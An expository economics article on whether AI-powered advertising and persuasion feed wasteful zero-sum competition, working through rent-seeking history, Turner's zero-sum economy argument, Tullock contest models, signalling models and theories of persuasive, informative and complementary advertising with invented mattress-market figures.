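# Does AI Feed Wasteful Competition for Attention and Persuasion?

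## The claim that AI's gains will be spent on competition between rivals

Companies, political campaigns and online services use artificial intelligence (AI) to write adverts, choose who sees them, argue a case and hold people's attention. Much of this work is meant to beat a rival, such as another brand, another candidate or another app on the same phone. Economists have argued for more than a century that such efforts can cancel out, leaving the rivals where they started but with less money. AI makes these efforts cheaper, which could either reduce the waste or increase it.

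Take two firms that sell mattresses online. People mostly buy a mattress when the old one wears out, so suppose the market has a fixed size and is worth $100 million a year to the two firms before they pay for marketing. They split it evenly. A software company then offers an AI tool, at $5 million a year, that writes a firm's adverts and picks the people to send them to. A firm that has the tool while its rival does not takes $10 million of business from that rival. If both have it, the split goes back to even. With these invented figures, a firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars comes out like this:

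| | Rival does without the tool | Rival buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the tool | 55 | 45 |
| Firm does without | 50 | 40 |

Buying leaves a firm $5 million better off in either column. So both firms buy, and both end up with 45 instead of 50, with the same market shares as before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better with one choice whatever the other side does, yet both do worse when both make that choice than when neither does.

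The mattress market is a contest, a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize that their spending does not enlarge. The $10 million that a firm takes if it alone buys the tool is business stealing, sales that a firm's advertising takes from rivals. The opposite is market expansion, an increase in total sales of that type of product. If the adverts got people to replace worn-out mattresses sooner, and the market grew to $120 million, both firms would finish with $55 million and there would be no dilemma.

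The one-adopter effect is the gain a tool brings a user whose rivals don't have it, which is $10 million of extra business in this example. The all-adopter effect is what remains of that gain, for users and everyone else, once all rivals have the tool. In this example, the firms keep none of the extra business and each has a $5 million bill. A trial that gives the tool to one firm measures only the one-adopter effect, so it can show a large, real gain that disappears when the tool spreads.

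"Everyone else" includes the customers. Better-aimed adverts might lead some of them to a mattress that suits them. But they might also get twice as much email, and the time they spend deleting it is an external cost, meaning a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The firms' $10 million bill, however, overstates the waste, because part of it is profit, which just moves money from the firms to the software company. Society loses the staff time, chips and electricity that could have gone to something else.

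Both tools in this story were aligned with the user, in that each did what the firm operating it wanted. To be aligned with society, a tool would also have to take account of its effects on everyone else. The worry is that competition can make tools harmful in combination even when each one serves its user faithfully.

### From combative advertising to rent-seeking

The idea is much older than AI. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) traces it to the British economist Alfred Marshall, who in 1919 distinguished constructive from combative advertising. Constructive adverts tell people that a product exists, where to find it and what it does. Combative adverts mostly repeat a name, apparently to move buyers from one seller to another. Marshall complained that in some retail trades most competitive adverts "waste much of their force in neutralizing the force of rivals" (reprinted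 in Conversable Economist, *The Case For and Against Advertising*, 2012).

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, Arthur Pigou, turned the complaint into an argument about incentives. A firm invests according to what it will earn, which can differ from what the community gains. Pigou compared competitive advertising to national spending on armaments, which also benefits the spender. If two rivals make equal efforts to draw customers from each other, the result is the same as if neither had tried. He cited, among other examples, a 1908 memorandum on British railways, whose senior officials spent much of their time scheming to win traffic from other lines, time they could have spent running their own more cheaply.

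Pigou did not regard all advertising as competitive. He said that some adverts, such as those for new machines and life insurance, inform people of things they need. Others create enough new demand to make mass production, and so lower prices, possible. He called the strictly competitive share of advertising considerable but declined to estimate it. Anyone applying his argument to AI would also need to estimate how much of its use is strictly competitive.

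The modern version came out of a puzzle about monopoly. Economists used to measure a monopoly's harm by the purchases its high prices prevented, and treated its extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners. By that measure, Arnold Harberger had put the harm at only about 0.1% of gross national product for the United States in the 1950s, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. In 1967 Gordon Tullock published *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, which began with the problem that studies kept finding very small costs for practices economists deplored. His answer, as Hillman and Long (2017) explain in *Rent Seeking*, was that people will spend resources to get a transfer or to stop someone else getting it. Theft is the clearest example. The stolen money still exists, but the thieves, including those who came away with nothing, have used up time and equipment that could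 have produced something.

Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Her 1974 paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, was about import licences. Where a government allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could win more of them by building capacity it had no use for. This was rational for every firm even when the national total of licences was fixed. The mattress sellers face the same incentive, but they spend on software instead of factories. Krueger estimated that rents (the value of the privileges people could compete for) came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968.

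Those percentages measure the value of the prizes, not the waste. Krueger wrote that it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how hard people competed for the licences. Her early model assumed that rivals would together spend the full value of the prize competing for it. Economists call the share they spend dissipation. Tullock himself later doubted that it was complete, because he saw much less rent-seeking than he would expect from the size of the prizes. Some critics also dispute what counts as waste. A writer for the Independent Institute saw nothing obviously wasteful in buying a lock for the front door, since private precautions are cheaper than a round-the-clock police guard.

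Hillman and Long describe a rent-seeking contest as one of persuasion, in which people compete to influence whoever awards the privilege. A technology that makes persuasion easier therefore directly affects such contests. But the analogy with advertising is imperfect, because a shopper, unlike a victim of theft, may learn something useful from an advert, even one meant only to take a sale from a competitor.

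### Adair Turner's argument

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, has made the fullest case that technology's gains will be spent on this kind of competition. In *Capitalism in the age of robots*, a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, Turner (2018) imagined 100 farmers who learn to grow the same amount of food with only 50 of them. In the usual story, the other 50 go to work in factories, and everyone gets cars and washing machines as well as food. Turner asked what happens if 25 of them become criminals and the other 25 become police. Farm productivity has doubled and everyone is still working, but people have no more to consume than before.

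Turner thought a good deal of modern work was partly zero-sum. His list included cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, lawyers on both sides of a case, tax accountants and tax officials, much of financial trading, political campaigning, and marketing that promotes one brand at another's expense. His test, from an August 2018 article, *We're living in the age of the zero-sum economy*, was whether more skill, effort and technology on one side can raise human welfare, given those on the other side. Even the work of a talented fundraiser who believes passionately in a charity can fail this test, if all the new donations would have gone to another good charity. Turner did not consider such work pointless or shameful. He counted much of his own career as work of this kind, and said he would rather live with competing brands and policies than without them.

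In Turner's argument, employment in car-making falls when robots build cars because people want only so many cars. Demand for legal research has no such limit, because each lawyer wants to be better prepared than the opposing one. AI that searches every precedent may simply lead both sides to research each case more intensively. Turner therefore expected a growing share of human work to be zero-sum as machines take over the production of goods. People could instead take the gains as leisure, but he doubted they would do so fully, since they compete for status and for scarce things such as well-placed houses.

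Turner illustrated the possible scale with assumed numbers. If every activity in the economy became 2% more productive each year, while zero-sum work grew from 20% to 30% of the economy over 25 years, the output that matters to welfare would grow by 1.46% a year. It would rise by about 44% over the period, compared with 64% if the shares had stayed constant. This is a serious loss, but well short of all the gains, and it depends on an assumption about shares that nobody has measured. As evidence that zero-sum work has grown, Turner noted that finance and business services rose from 15% to 18% of American jobs in 20 years. This is weak support because a software contractor who makes a warehouse run better can fall into the same category as a brand consultant, and Turner acknowledged that many jobs mix zero-sum work with work that adds to welfare.

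In a February 2025 column for Project Syndicate, Turner applied his argument to language models. He argued that when opposing law firms can both use them to analyse every precedent, neither gets a lasting advantage. He noted that pay and employment in commercial law were still growing after two decades of warnings about automation. He made the same argument about marketing departments, which can use AI to aim their messages better, but if competitors do the same, consumers gain nothing and GDP does not rise.

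The conclusion about consumers doesn't follow from the premise. When competitors match each other, the firms' gains cancel, but their messages can still be useful to the people who read them. Similarly, two equally well-prepared lawyers might leave their clients no better off on average and still help a judge reach a more accurate ruling.

### Why GDP is a poor test

Economic growth figures can't settle the matter. Turner's own account of GDP explains that whether a zero-sum activity appears in them depends largely on who pays for it. Divorce lawyers count towards GDP because households pay them directly. A company's lawyers and marketers are a cost of making whatever the company sells, so when it spends more on them, either its profits fall or its prices rise, and real GDP doesn't change.

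Turner argued, on the other hand, that AI may produce enormous gains in welfare that GDP also misses. He imagined a drug that gives everyone a healthy life to the age of 100. While the patent lasts, sales of the drug add a lot to GDP. Once it expires, the price falls towards the cost of manufacture, which is close to nothing if robots make the drug. People still live to 100, but the drug almost disappears from GDP. GDP can miss harms too, and the Project Syndicate column gave the example of scams that use faked video and audio.

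A single product can have both effects. In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy* (May 2026), the writer Dan Davies and the economist Brad DeLong discussed Google's AI-driven search box. Davies found it useful but would not pay for it, and any extra time he spent there came mostly from other sites. He thought Google was investing largely to defend what it had. A monopolist that earns 100, and expects to earn 50 without a big investment or 90 with one, will pay up to 40 for that investment, even though its profits fall either way. DeLong added that adverts can help people find products that fit their needs, a real benefit that is hard to measure, but can also get them to buy things they later regret.

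Growth figures so far are consistent with Turner's forecast. In April, Frey (2026) wrote in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that AI had not yet produced an American productivity boom. Unlike Turner, Frey blamed a bottleneck that earlier digital tools had largely avoided. Slow growth could come from rivals' efforts cancelling out, from benefits that have no price, or from this bottleneck, and the growth figures alone don't show which.

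### Three links to test

AI's gains will be lost in competition for attention and persuasion only if three things are true: AI makes persuasion cheaper or stronger, rivals match each other, and the audience gains nothing or loses. It is better to test each of these separately than to judge the claim as a whole.

Whether AI makes persuasion cheaper or stronger is the easiest part of this claim to study. Researchers can randomly assign people to see a message written by a person or a model, then compare what they buy, believe or donate. Firms can do the same with adverts. These experiments provide good evidence about the one-adopter effect but little about anything else.

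Finding out whether rivals match each other requires market-wide data on how many sellers or job applicants have adopted a tool, what happened to their total spending, and whether early users kept their lead. Until such data exist, researchers can study how rivals might respond by having language models compete for the same customers or voters in simulated markets. If rivals can't keep up because one firm has better data or a better model, that firm gains a lasting advantage. This may also be bad for customers, but it is a different problem from wasted effort. Even if rivals do match each other, their total spending could rise or fall. Two firms that each replace an expensive agency with a cheap tool could end up spending less than before, and researchers can use formal contest models to work out when this will happen.

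Whether this competition is wasteful depends on whether the audience gains, which is the hardest question to answer. Economists' models of advertising give conflicting answers, depending on whether adverts inform people, change their tastes or add to their enjoyment of a product. The most useful evidence comes from events that affect all rivals at once, such as a ban or a tax. Conversable Economist quotes research on Austria's 5% tax on advertising, which found that adverts had raised prices in alcohol, tobacco and transport and lowered them in food. On average adverts lowered prices, and the researcher estimated that abolishing the tax would cut consumer prices by about 0.25 percentage points. This is evidence against a general claim that adverts cancel out and leave the public with nothing, though prices are weak evidence of whether people were glad to have what they bought.

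When a service is free, researchers have to ask users what it is worth to them, including whether they would prefer that nobody had it. Estimates for the whole economy, such as one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, have to build on these answers, so any errors in the answers carry over into the estimates.

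## Contest models: how much of an efficiency gain rivals use up

When AI cuts the cost of advertising, rivals can keep the saving or spend it on more adverts. Economists usually study this choice with a model that Tullock published in 1980, in which rivals compete for a prize by buying something like lottery tickets. In the model's simplest version, rivals spend the whole saving on more adverts.

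### Why cheaper messages may save nothing

Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how many messages to send, x, and pays c for each one. Rival 1's share of the prize is

x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

This share can also stand for the firm's chance of winning the whole prize, as when two parties buy adverts before an election. The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, messages make no difference. At r = 1, a firm that sends 60% of the messages gets 60% of the prize, and at r = 2, against a single rival, it gets 69%.

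A rival keeps adding messages until the next one would bring in no more than it costs. When everyone sends the same number, x, one more message raises the sender's share by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting it equal to c gives

x = rV(n − 1)/(n²c)

Each rival therefore spends cx = rV(n − 1)/n², and all of them together spend

rV(n − 1)/n

The cost of a message does not affect how much each rival spends. If the cost halves, each rival sends twice as many messages. A firm is buying a share of all the messages sent, and when everyone's messages get cheaper in the same proportion, a dollar still buys the same share.

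Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives these formulas for r up to 1. They also hold for r up to n/(n − 1), where each rival's profit, V(n − r(n − 1))/n², falls to zero. Above that limit, a rival would do better to send nothing, so equal spending can't be an equilibrium (a set of choices that no rival can improve on by changing its own). The limit is 2 for two rivals and barely above 1 for a large number.

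The two mattress sellers again compete for a market worth $100 million, but now they decide how much marketing to do. With r = 1 and a cost of $1 a message, each sends 25 million messages, wins half the market and keeps $25 million after spending $25 million. Then one firm gets an AI tool that halves its cost per message. It sends 44.4 million messages to its rival's 22.2 million and takes two-thirds of the market. Both firms now spend $22.2 million, which leaves the first with $44.4 million and the second with $11.1 million. Once the rival has the tool too, each sends 50 million messages, twice as many as at the start, but again spends $25 million and keeps $25 million.

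So far the tool has been free. If it costs $5 million a year, profits in millions of dollars look like this:

| | Rival does without the tool | Rival buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the tool | 39.4 | 20 |
| Firm does without | 25 | 11.1 |

Buying is better in both columns, so both firms buy and end up with $20 million instead of $25 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first mattress example, except that the firms now choose their own spending. The vendor could also charge much more than $5 million. A firm whose rival has the tool would pay up to $13.9 million to avoid being without it. If both firms paid that much, neither would gain an advantage, and each would be left with $11.1 million, less than half of what it would have had if neither had bought the tool.

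### What raises or lowers the total

Other changes do affect total spending. Raising r from 1 to 1.5 would increase the two firms' combined spending from $50 million to $75 million. With r still at 1, total spending would also reach $75 million if two more firms entered the market, or if the prize were $150 million instead of $100 million.

Rivals spend less in total when one has a lasting cost advantage. If one firm's messages cost half as much as the other's, the two spend $44.4 million in total. If they cost a tenth as much, the total is only $16.5 million, because the weaker firm nearly gives up and the stronger one needs little effort to stay ahead. The stronger firm then keeps $82.6 million.

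AI clearly lowers the cost of a message, but that alone changes nothing here. Its effects on the other quantities have to be inferred. The most likely effect seems to be more entry, since a one-person business can now run the kind of campaign that used to need an agency. Corchón models entry by letting people choose between the contest and productive work, so they keep entering until the contest pays no better. With r = 1, two firms enter the mattress market if each has to give up $25 million of other income to do so. If each gives up only $4 million, five enter, and their total marketing spending rises from $50 million to $80 million. The total income they give up falls from $50 million to $20 million, so the full cost is $100 million in both cases. Free entry uses up the whole prize, and easier entry means that more of it is spent on marketing.

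AI could raise or lower decisiveness. A shopping assistant that compares every offer and buys the best one would turn a small lead into a sale. But if AI makes every advert equally polished, buyers may stop noticing polish. Asymmetry depends on who can get the technology. A cost advantage won't last if the rival can buy the same tool next month, but a firm with unusually good customer data might keep one for years. AI seems less likely to change the size of the prize in an established market such as mattresses.

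### Messages that are meant to prove something

A job applicant who spends a weekend on an application may be trying to show that they are good, as well as to get noticed. Economists call this signalling, which means doing something that would take a weaker candidate too much effort to be worth copying. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) shows that, in a standard model, making the test easier does not change the share of the reward that candidates use up.

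In their model each candidate has a quality, θ, that only the candidate knows. Being taken for someone of quality θ brings a reward of sθ^β, where s is the size of the stakes and β is how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality. The cost of an action is its difficulty, which is the same for everyone, multiplied by a personal strain of θ^(−σ). A larger σ means that the strain falls faster as quality rises. If everyone's action ends up revealing their quality, then every candidate uses up the same share of the reward:

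β / (β + σ)

The share is a half when σ and β are both 1, as in the textbook version, and a quarter when σ is 3 and β is 1.

This result follows from a candidate's option to do slightly more and pass for someone slightly better. The extra cost has to match the extra reward, sβθ^(β−1), or the candidate would do it. Dividing that reward by the candidate's strain gives the rate at which the chosen action's difficulty must rise with quality, sβθ^(β+σ−1). Adding up that rate from the lowest quality to θ gives a total difficulty of sβθ^(β+σ)/(β + σ). Multiplying by the strain gives the candidate's cost, sβθ^β/(β + σ). Dividing that cost by the reward leaves β/(β + σ).

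A strong candidate has to do just enough that a slightly weaker one won't try to match it. If AI halves the work in every application, the weaker candidate would now find the old standard worth matching, so the stronger one does more, until it is putting in as much work as before. Higher stakes increase the work candidates put in, but not as a share of what is at stake.

This covers only AI that saves everyone the same proportion of effort. A tool that helps weak candidates most would lower σ, and with β at 1, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the waste from a half to two-thirds. If writing became equally easy for everyone, no amount of it could separate the strong from the weak, and employers would have to judge them on something else. (Studies of AI-written cover letters, which a later section covers, bear on whether this is happening.)

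Frankel and Kartik also apply the formula to tournaments, where candidates compete for a limited number of places. More candidates or fewer places mean more waste. With N candidates for one place, evenly spread qualities and σ equal to 1, they waste a share of (N − 1)/N, the same as in Tullock's contest with r = 1.

But the two models respond differently when each extra message costs more than the last. If sending x messages costs x^γ, with γ above 1, the rivals in Tullock's contest use up only (1/γ)(n − 1)/n of the prize, whereas the waste from signalling stays the same. This matters for AI because human copywriters get tired and good ones are scarce, while a language model can write its thousandth advert as cheaply as its first. If AI brought γ down from 2 to 1, two rivals would together spend half the prize instead of a quarter. So AI could increase total spending by removing the rising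 costs that held rivals back, even though an equal percentage cut in all costs would not. This too is inference, and it depends on how steeply costs rose before AI.

Frankel and Kartik state that their result requires the burden of a test to separate neatly into difficulty and strain, and candidates to differ in only one respect. If some people are better at tests than their ability would suggest, an easier test could change the share wasted. The result also assumes that every candidate ends up fully distinguished from the others, but in practice some may settle for looking alike, which can be less of a burden.

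The formula also leaves out what employers gain from knowing which workers are good. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which firms invest more in better workers. When β and σ both equal 2, signalling uses up half the reward, but it is still better than having no information if the standard deviation of workers' quality is larger than the average, which requires a very unequal group of workers.

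### Publishing, PhD places and layoffs

Academic journals come close to the textbook contest, because a journal that accepts a set share of submissions can't accept a larger share when everyone tries harder. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models authors who polish their papers before submitting them. They all polish equally, so each has the same chance of acceptance as if none had polished, and the effort is entirely wasted.

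Reviewers can also use AI to write a plausible report without reading the paper. In Hakobyan's baseline figures, once AI is good enough to make this worthwhile, the share of reviewers doing real work drops from all of them to one in eight. Polish then has less influence on the decision (in contest terms, decisiveness falls), so authors do less of it and are better off. The competition is less wasteful, but only because most reviewers have stopped doing real work. The journal is worse off because it picks worse papers.

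Cheaper polish changes total spending in this model, whereas cheaper messages don't in Tullock's. An author's chance of success depends on how far the paper is ahead of the others, not on the ratio of their efforts. With the cost function in Hakobyan's numerical examples, halving the cost of polish doubles the total that authors spend on it. Corchón's survey gives one argument for using ratios, which is that the odds shouldn't change when someone counts spending in cents instead of dollars. But Corchón adds that this argument is less clear when effort means attention or the quality of work. Ratios seem reasonable for the number of adverts a firm sends, but the absolute lead may matter for how persuasive each advert is. In that case, cheaper AI could increase total spending.

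Hakobyan also assumes that AI improves a paper's presentation but not its content. That assumption is out of date, and work that improves the research itself isn't wasted even if everyone's chance of acceptance stays the same.

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, applies similar reasoning to research assistants who work for professors in the hope of a place on a top PhD programme. If AI makes all of them more productive, more of them earn strong recommendations. The number of places stays the same, so each recommendation is worth less, and competition uses up at least part of the gain. Wang doesn't estimate how much. As one test, Wang proposes checking whether the share of assistants who get into top programmes stays flat as AI spreads. But a flat share wouldn't show that the assistants' extra effort was wasted, because a fixed number of places would keep it flat even if their research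 had become far more useful.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models job automation in an industry where each firm decides how many of its tasks to hand to AI. Automating a task saves the firm money, but the worker who used to do it then spends less on the industry's products. If N firms share the customers equally, the firm that automates bears only 1/N of the lost sales and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together, and the gap is wider in industries with more firms.

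They illustrate this with AI that costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers who recover 30% of their lost pay. With a very large number of firms, automation is then twice the level that would be best for the firms as a group. This result depends heavily on the assumed spending share, and few people spend half their income on what their own industry makes. At 5%, the same formula gives only about 5% too much automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also cut their spending in other industries.

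In this model, unlike in a contest, the saving on each task is real and does not cancel out. But the paper adds a contest by letting AI raise output as well as cut costs. Each firm then hopes to take market share by automating more than its rivals, but because they all do this, their shares stay the same. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, and it means that better AI leads to more over-automation. Better AI also lowers prices, however, and the paper says explicitly that it has not shown that total welfare falls. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, the problem would reverse and firms would automate too little. The paper describes its result as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

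### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic contest has a fixed prize, but adverts can also enlarge a market. Corchón's survey includes a version in which the prize grows with total effort. Suppose that every message adds 25 cents to the value of the mattress market, and that r is still 1. At $1 a message, the two firms spend a total of $66.7 million and the market grows to $116.7 million. At 50 cents a message, they spend $100 million and the market grows to $150 million. Each firm keeps $25 million in both cases, because this time the lower price raises total spending by $33.3 million, as much as it adds to the market.

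The reason is that each message still costs the industry more than it brings in. If the cost fell below 25 cents, messages would pay for themselves, and in this version of the model the firms would keep sending more without limit. In a real market, they would run out of people who need a mattress. So cheaper adverts leave the firms no better off when adverts enlarge the market only slightly, but the firms could gain if each advert brought in more than it cost.

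Two equal firms would both be better off if neither advertised and they split the market. But a firm whose messages cost less than about 41% of its rival's does better when both advertise, so it would not want them to stop. Corchón points out that a contest between unequal rivals can also do some good, since the prize tends to go to whoever values it most or has the lowest costs. That is useful when a government is choosing a contractor, but less so when the advantage is in advertising, because the firm with the cheapest messages may not make the best mattress.

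In a 1989 test of these models by Millner and Pratt, pairs of people competed for $8 and spent an average of $2.24 each, compared with a predicted $2. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports that most later experiments support the predicted directions of change, but the amounts spent are often far from the predictions. Across 30 experiments, participants spent a median of 72% more than predicted, and in several of them they lost money on average.

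People seem to overspend in contests partly because they like winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. Mistakes also play a part. In another of his experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and each was predicted to spend 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average when spending was capped at 60, and 21.0 when it was capped at 40, though neither cap should have affected a player who made no errors. An AI system that sets a marketing budget might make fewer such mistakes, but it could still overspend if its operator told it to maximise market share instead of profit.

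These models are therefore better at predicting whether spending will rise or fall than how much there will be. Estimating the amount in a real market would require figures for the market's decisiveness and the profit at stake, and neither is easy to observe.

The basic model also assumes that the messages neither help nor harm the people who receive them. Leaving aside what the tool cost, the mattress sellers' profits and total spending were the same when both had it as they were at the start. The only change was that customers received 100 million messages instead of 50 million. The extra messages do $2.5 million of harm if reading or deleting each one takes five cents' worth of someone's time, or $2.5 million of good if each is worth five cents because it tells the buyer about a better or cheaper mattress.

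## Models of advertising and of competing persuaders

Whether 50 million extra mattress adverts help people or just annoy them depends on why people respond to adverts. Bagwell sorts economists' answers into three views. The persuasive view is that adverts change what people want. The informative view is that people learn about products and prices from them. The complementary view is that people consume an advert along with the product, as when they gain prestige from owning a famous brand's product. Bagwell concludes that no single view fits every market.

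### Adverts that change tastes

Economists normally treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer expects to gain from it, but it is much weaker evidence if an advert created the desire for the product. The economist Braithwaite argued in 1928 that adverts lead people to buy goods that suit them badly, at prices raised by the cost of the adverts. An established brand also keeps rivals out, because a newcomer has to build a reputation against one that already exists. AI reduces the newcomer's cost of building a reputation, but it also reduces the established firm's costs.

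Dixit and Norman's *Advertising and Welfare* (1976) found that, for a small campaign, it hardly matters to this argument whether we judge by the tastes people had before the advert or those they have after it. If advertising raises the price, a monopolist does too much of it by either standard.

Suppose a single firm makes all the mattresses, at a cost of $200 each, and can sell (1,000 − p) thousand a year at a price of p dollars. Its most profitable price is $600, at which it sells 400,000. A campaign then raises what every potential buyer would pay by $10. The firm's most profitable price rises to $605 and its sales to 405,000, which adds $4.03 million to its profit before the cost of the campaign.

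About half of that comes from charging $5 more for the 400,000 mattresses the firm was selling anyway. This $2 million just moves from customers to the firm. Society gains only from the 5,000 extra mattresses. Their buyers value them at $597.50 on average by the old tastes, so they are worth $1.99 million after production costs, or $2.04 million by the new tastes. If the campaign costs $3 million, the firm runs it and makes an extra $1 million, but society loses about $1 million by either standard.

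In general, the change in welfare from a small increase in advertising is roughly

change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price)

A firm increases its advertising until more would no longer raise its profit. At that point the first term is zero and the second is negative, so society would be better off with slightly less advertising.

Some persuasive advertising still helps in this example, because the monopolist's high price keeps sales too low. Many people would pay more than the $200 a mattress costs to make but less than the $600 the firm charges. Adverts persuade some of them to buy, which partly undoes the harm of the high price. A campaign that costs less than about $2 million is therefore worth having, even judged by the tastes people had before the advertising.

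Cheaper AI advertising could help or harm society in this example. If AI cuts the cost of the campaign from $5 million to $3 million, the firm starts running it and society loses about $1 million. If AI cuts the cost from $3 million to $1 million, the campaign goes from a $1 million net loss for society to a $1 million net gain. A real firm has many possible campaigns, so AI would probably have both effects at once. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising gets stronger when there are several firms, since part of what each firm gains comes from the others.

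The result depends on advertising raising the price. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, considered the case where it doesn't. Whether there is too much advertising then depends on which tastes we use to judge it. Judged by the tastes people had before any adverts, there is too much, but Schmalensee called this reasoning circular because it assumes from the start that adverts push demand above what people truly want. Someone who treated people's tastes after heavy advertising as their true ones could conclude just as quickly that there is too little.

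### Adverts as part of the product

In a two-page comment, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to what the calculation leaves out. The 400,000 people who would have bought a mattress anyway now value it at $10 more. If the advert really has made owning the mattress more enjoyable, that is another $4 million of benefit, and the totals for the campaign look like this:

| How to value the campaign, before its cost | $ million |
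|---|---|
| The firm's extra profit | 4.03 |
| Benefit to society, by the old tastes | 1.99 |
| Benefit to society, by the new tastes | 2.04 |
| The same, plus existing buyers' extra enjoyment | 6.04 |

If the last row is right, the monopolist advertises too little, because it would turn down a campaign that costs $5 million and is worth $6 million to society. According to Schmalensee, Dixit and Norman thought it improper to count such benefits. Sales and prices can't settle the disagreement, since they are the same in every row.

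Shapiro (1980) made a different objection, which doesn't depend on anyone enjoying adverts. Dixit and Norman's calculation assumes that the mattresses sold before the campaign went to the people who want them most, judged by their tastes after the campaign. This must be true if there is only one customer, but when there are many, an advert may reach someone who would pay $900 but had never heard of the product. The calculation misses most of that person's gain.

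Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, developed the complementary view into a general theory. They assume that people have fixed tastes, including tastes about adverts. An advert raises demand for a product the way a film raises demand for popcorn. Adverts can then be classified by whether people would pay to see them or would have to be paid. If people would pay to see an advert, and it doesn't raise the product's price, a monopolist supplies too little advertising because it can't charge customers for all of the benefit.

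In this theory, an advert can make people worse off and still increase sales. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy compare adverts that stir up anxiety, envy or guilt to a divorce or the loss of a job, which also lead people to drink and smoke more. They think most television and radio adverts lower their audiences' wellbeing, and that the programmes are there to compensate. Quiggin (2006) concluded in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that most advertising is a "bad" by their own test. He pointed out that an advert works just as well if it makes people discontented with what they already own or lowers their opinion of a competing product.

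A viewer who accepts adverts in return for a free programme presumably finds the exchange worthwhile. Bagwell notes that this doesn't apply to adverts people can't avoid, such as those on a passing bus, and that firms may supply too many of these for the same reason they pollute too much.

On the complementary view, then, AI's effect depends on the kind of advert it makes. A model could learn what entertains each viewer or what they are insecure about. A firm that measures success by sales would count either as better targeting.

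### Adverts that inform

People can't buy a product they have never heard of, and they can't look for a lower price if searching takes too long. Economists who held the informative view of advertising, such as George Stigler and Lester Telser in the 1960s, argued that adverts solve these problems and increase competition, because sellers find it harder to overcharge customers who know several prices.

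Gerard Butters built the standard model in 1977. In it, many firms sell the same product and send adverts to people at random, and people buy only from firms whose adverts they have seen. Butters found that this market produces exactly the right amount of advertising. The firm with the highest price makes a sale only if the customer has seen no other advert, so it never takes a sale from a rival. If its price is also the most that customers would pay, it collects the whole benefit of the sale, so its gain from an advert equals society's. Because new firms can enter freely, firms with lower prices gain no more from an advert than this firm does.

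Suppose a mattress costs $200 to make and is worth $600 to everyone, and an advert costs $4 for each person it reaches. Firms advertise until the share of people who have seen no advert falls to 4/400, or 1%, which takes 4.6 adverts per person and costs $18.42. If AI halves the cost of an advert, that share falls to 0.5% and the number of adverts per person rises to 5.3, but their total cost falls to $10.60. Firms spend only a small part of the saving on more adverts, whereas rivals in the basic Tullock contest spend all of it on more messages. Customers are $9.82 better off on average, through lower prices and a better chance of hearing about the product.

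Schmalensee called Butters's result "very delicate". When Butters let people who had seen no adverts search for a seller themselves, he found too much advertising. Later models by Stegeman and by Stahl, which Bagwell describes, have too little. In Stegeman's model, customers differ in what they would pay, so even the firm with the highest price sells to some who would have paid more. The firm ignores their gain when it decides how much to advertise.

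*Informative Advertising with Differentiated Products* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1984) instead assumes that products differ. In its model, every advert is truthful and helps people find the product that suits them best, but firms still advertise too much because of business stealing. When an advert wins a customer from a rival, the firm gains its full profit margin on the sale, while society gains only as much as the new product suits that customer better than the old one, which may be very little.

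Bagwell sets out a simple version with two firms. Say one of them makes a soft mattress and the other a hard one. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two, and the less suitable mattress is worth up to t less to a customer than the ideal one. Each mattress costs c to make, and reaching a share φ of the public costs aφ²/2 per member of the public. In equilibrium

price = c + √(2at)

share each firm reaches = 2 / (1 + √(2a/t))

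profit per member of the public = 2a / (1 + √(2a/t))²

If an ideal mattress is worth $500, c is $200 and t is $100, then halving the cost of advertising has these effects:

| | a = $200 | a = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400 | $341 |
| Share of the public each firm reaches | 67% | 83% |
| Share that would be best for society | 59% | 77% |
| Each firm's profit per member of the public | $44 | $34 |

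Firms advertise too much both before and after advertising gets cheaper. But the change leaves customers an average of $67 better off, mainly because more of them can compare the two firms' prices, while the firms together lose $20 per customer. So even when rivals advertise too much, cheaper advertising doesn't necessarily make things worse. The firms are in something like the mattress sellers' prisoner's dilemma, but here their customers benefit.

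Whether truthful advertising is excessive depends on details of the market. Grossman and Shapiro assumed that everyone sees at least one advert, which rules out the benefit of reaching people who would otherwise buy nothing. Hamilton (2004), in *Informative Advertising in Concentrated, Differentiated Markets*, included that benefit in a model with two firms. He found that the firms advertise too little when their products are similar, because profit margins are then low and a sale taken from the rival earns little, and too much when their products are very different.

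In Hamilton's model, cheaper advertising moves prices and advertising closer to their best levels, as in the table, if the products are similar enough that anyone who sees an advert will buy. If the products are so different that some people would rather buy nothing than the wrong one, cheaper advertising raises prices and moves the market further from the best outcome.

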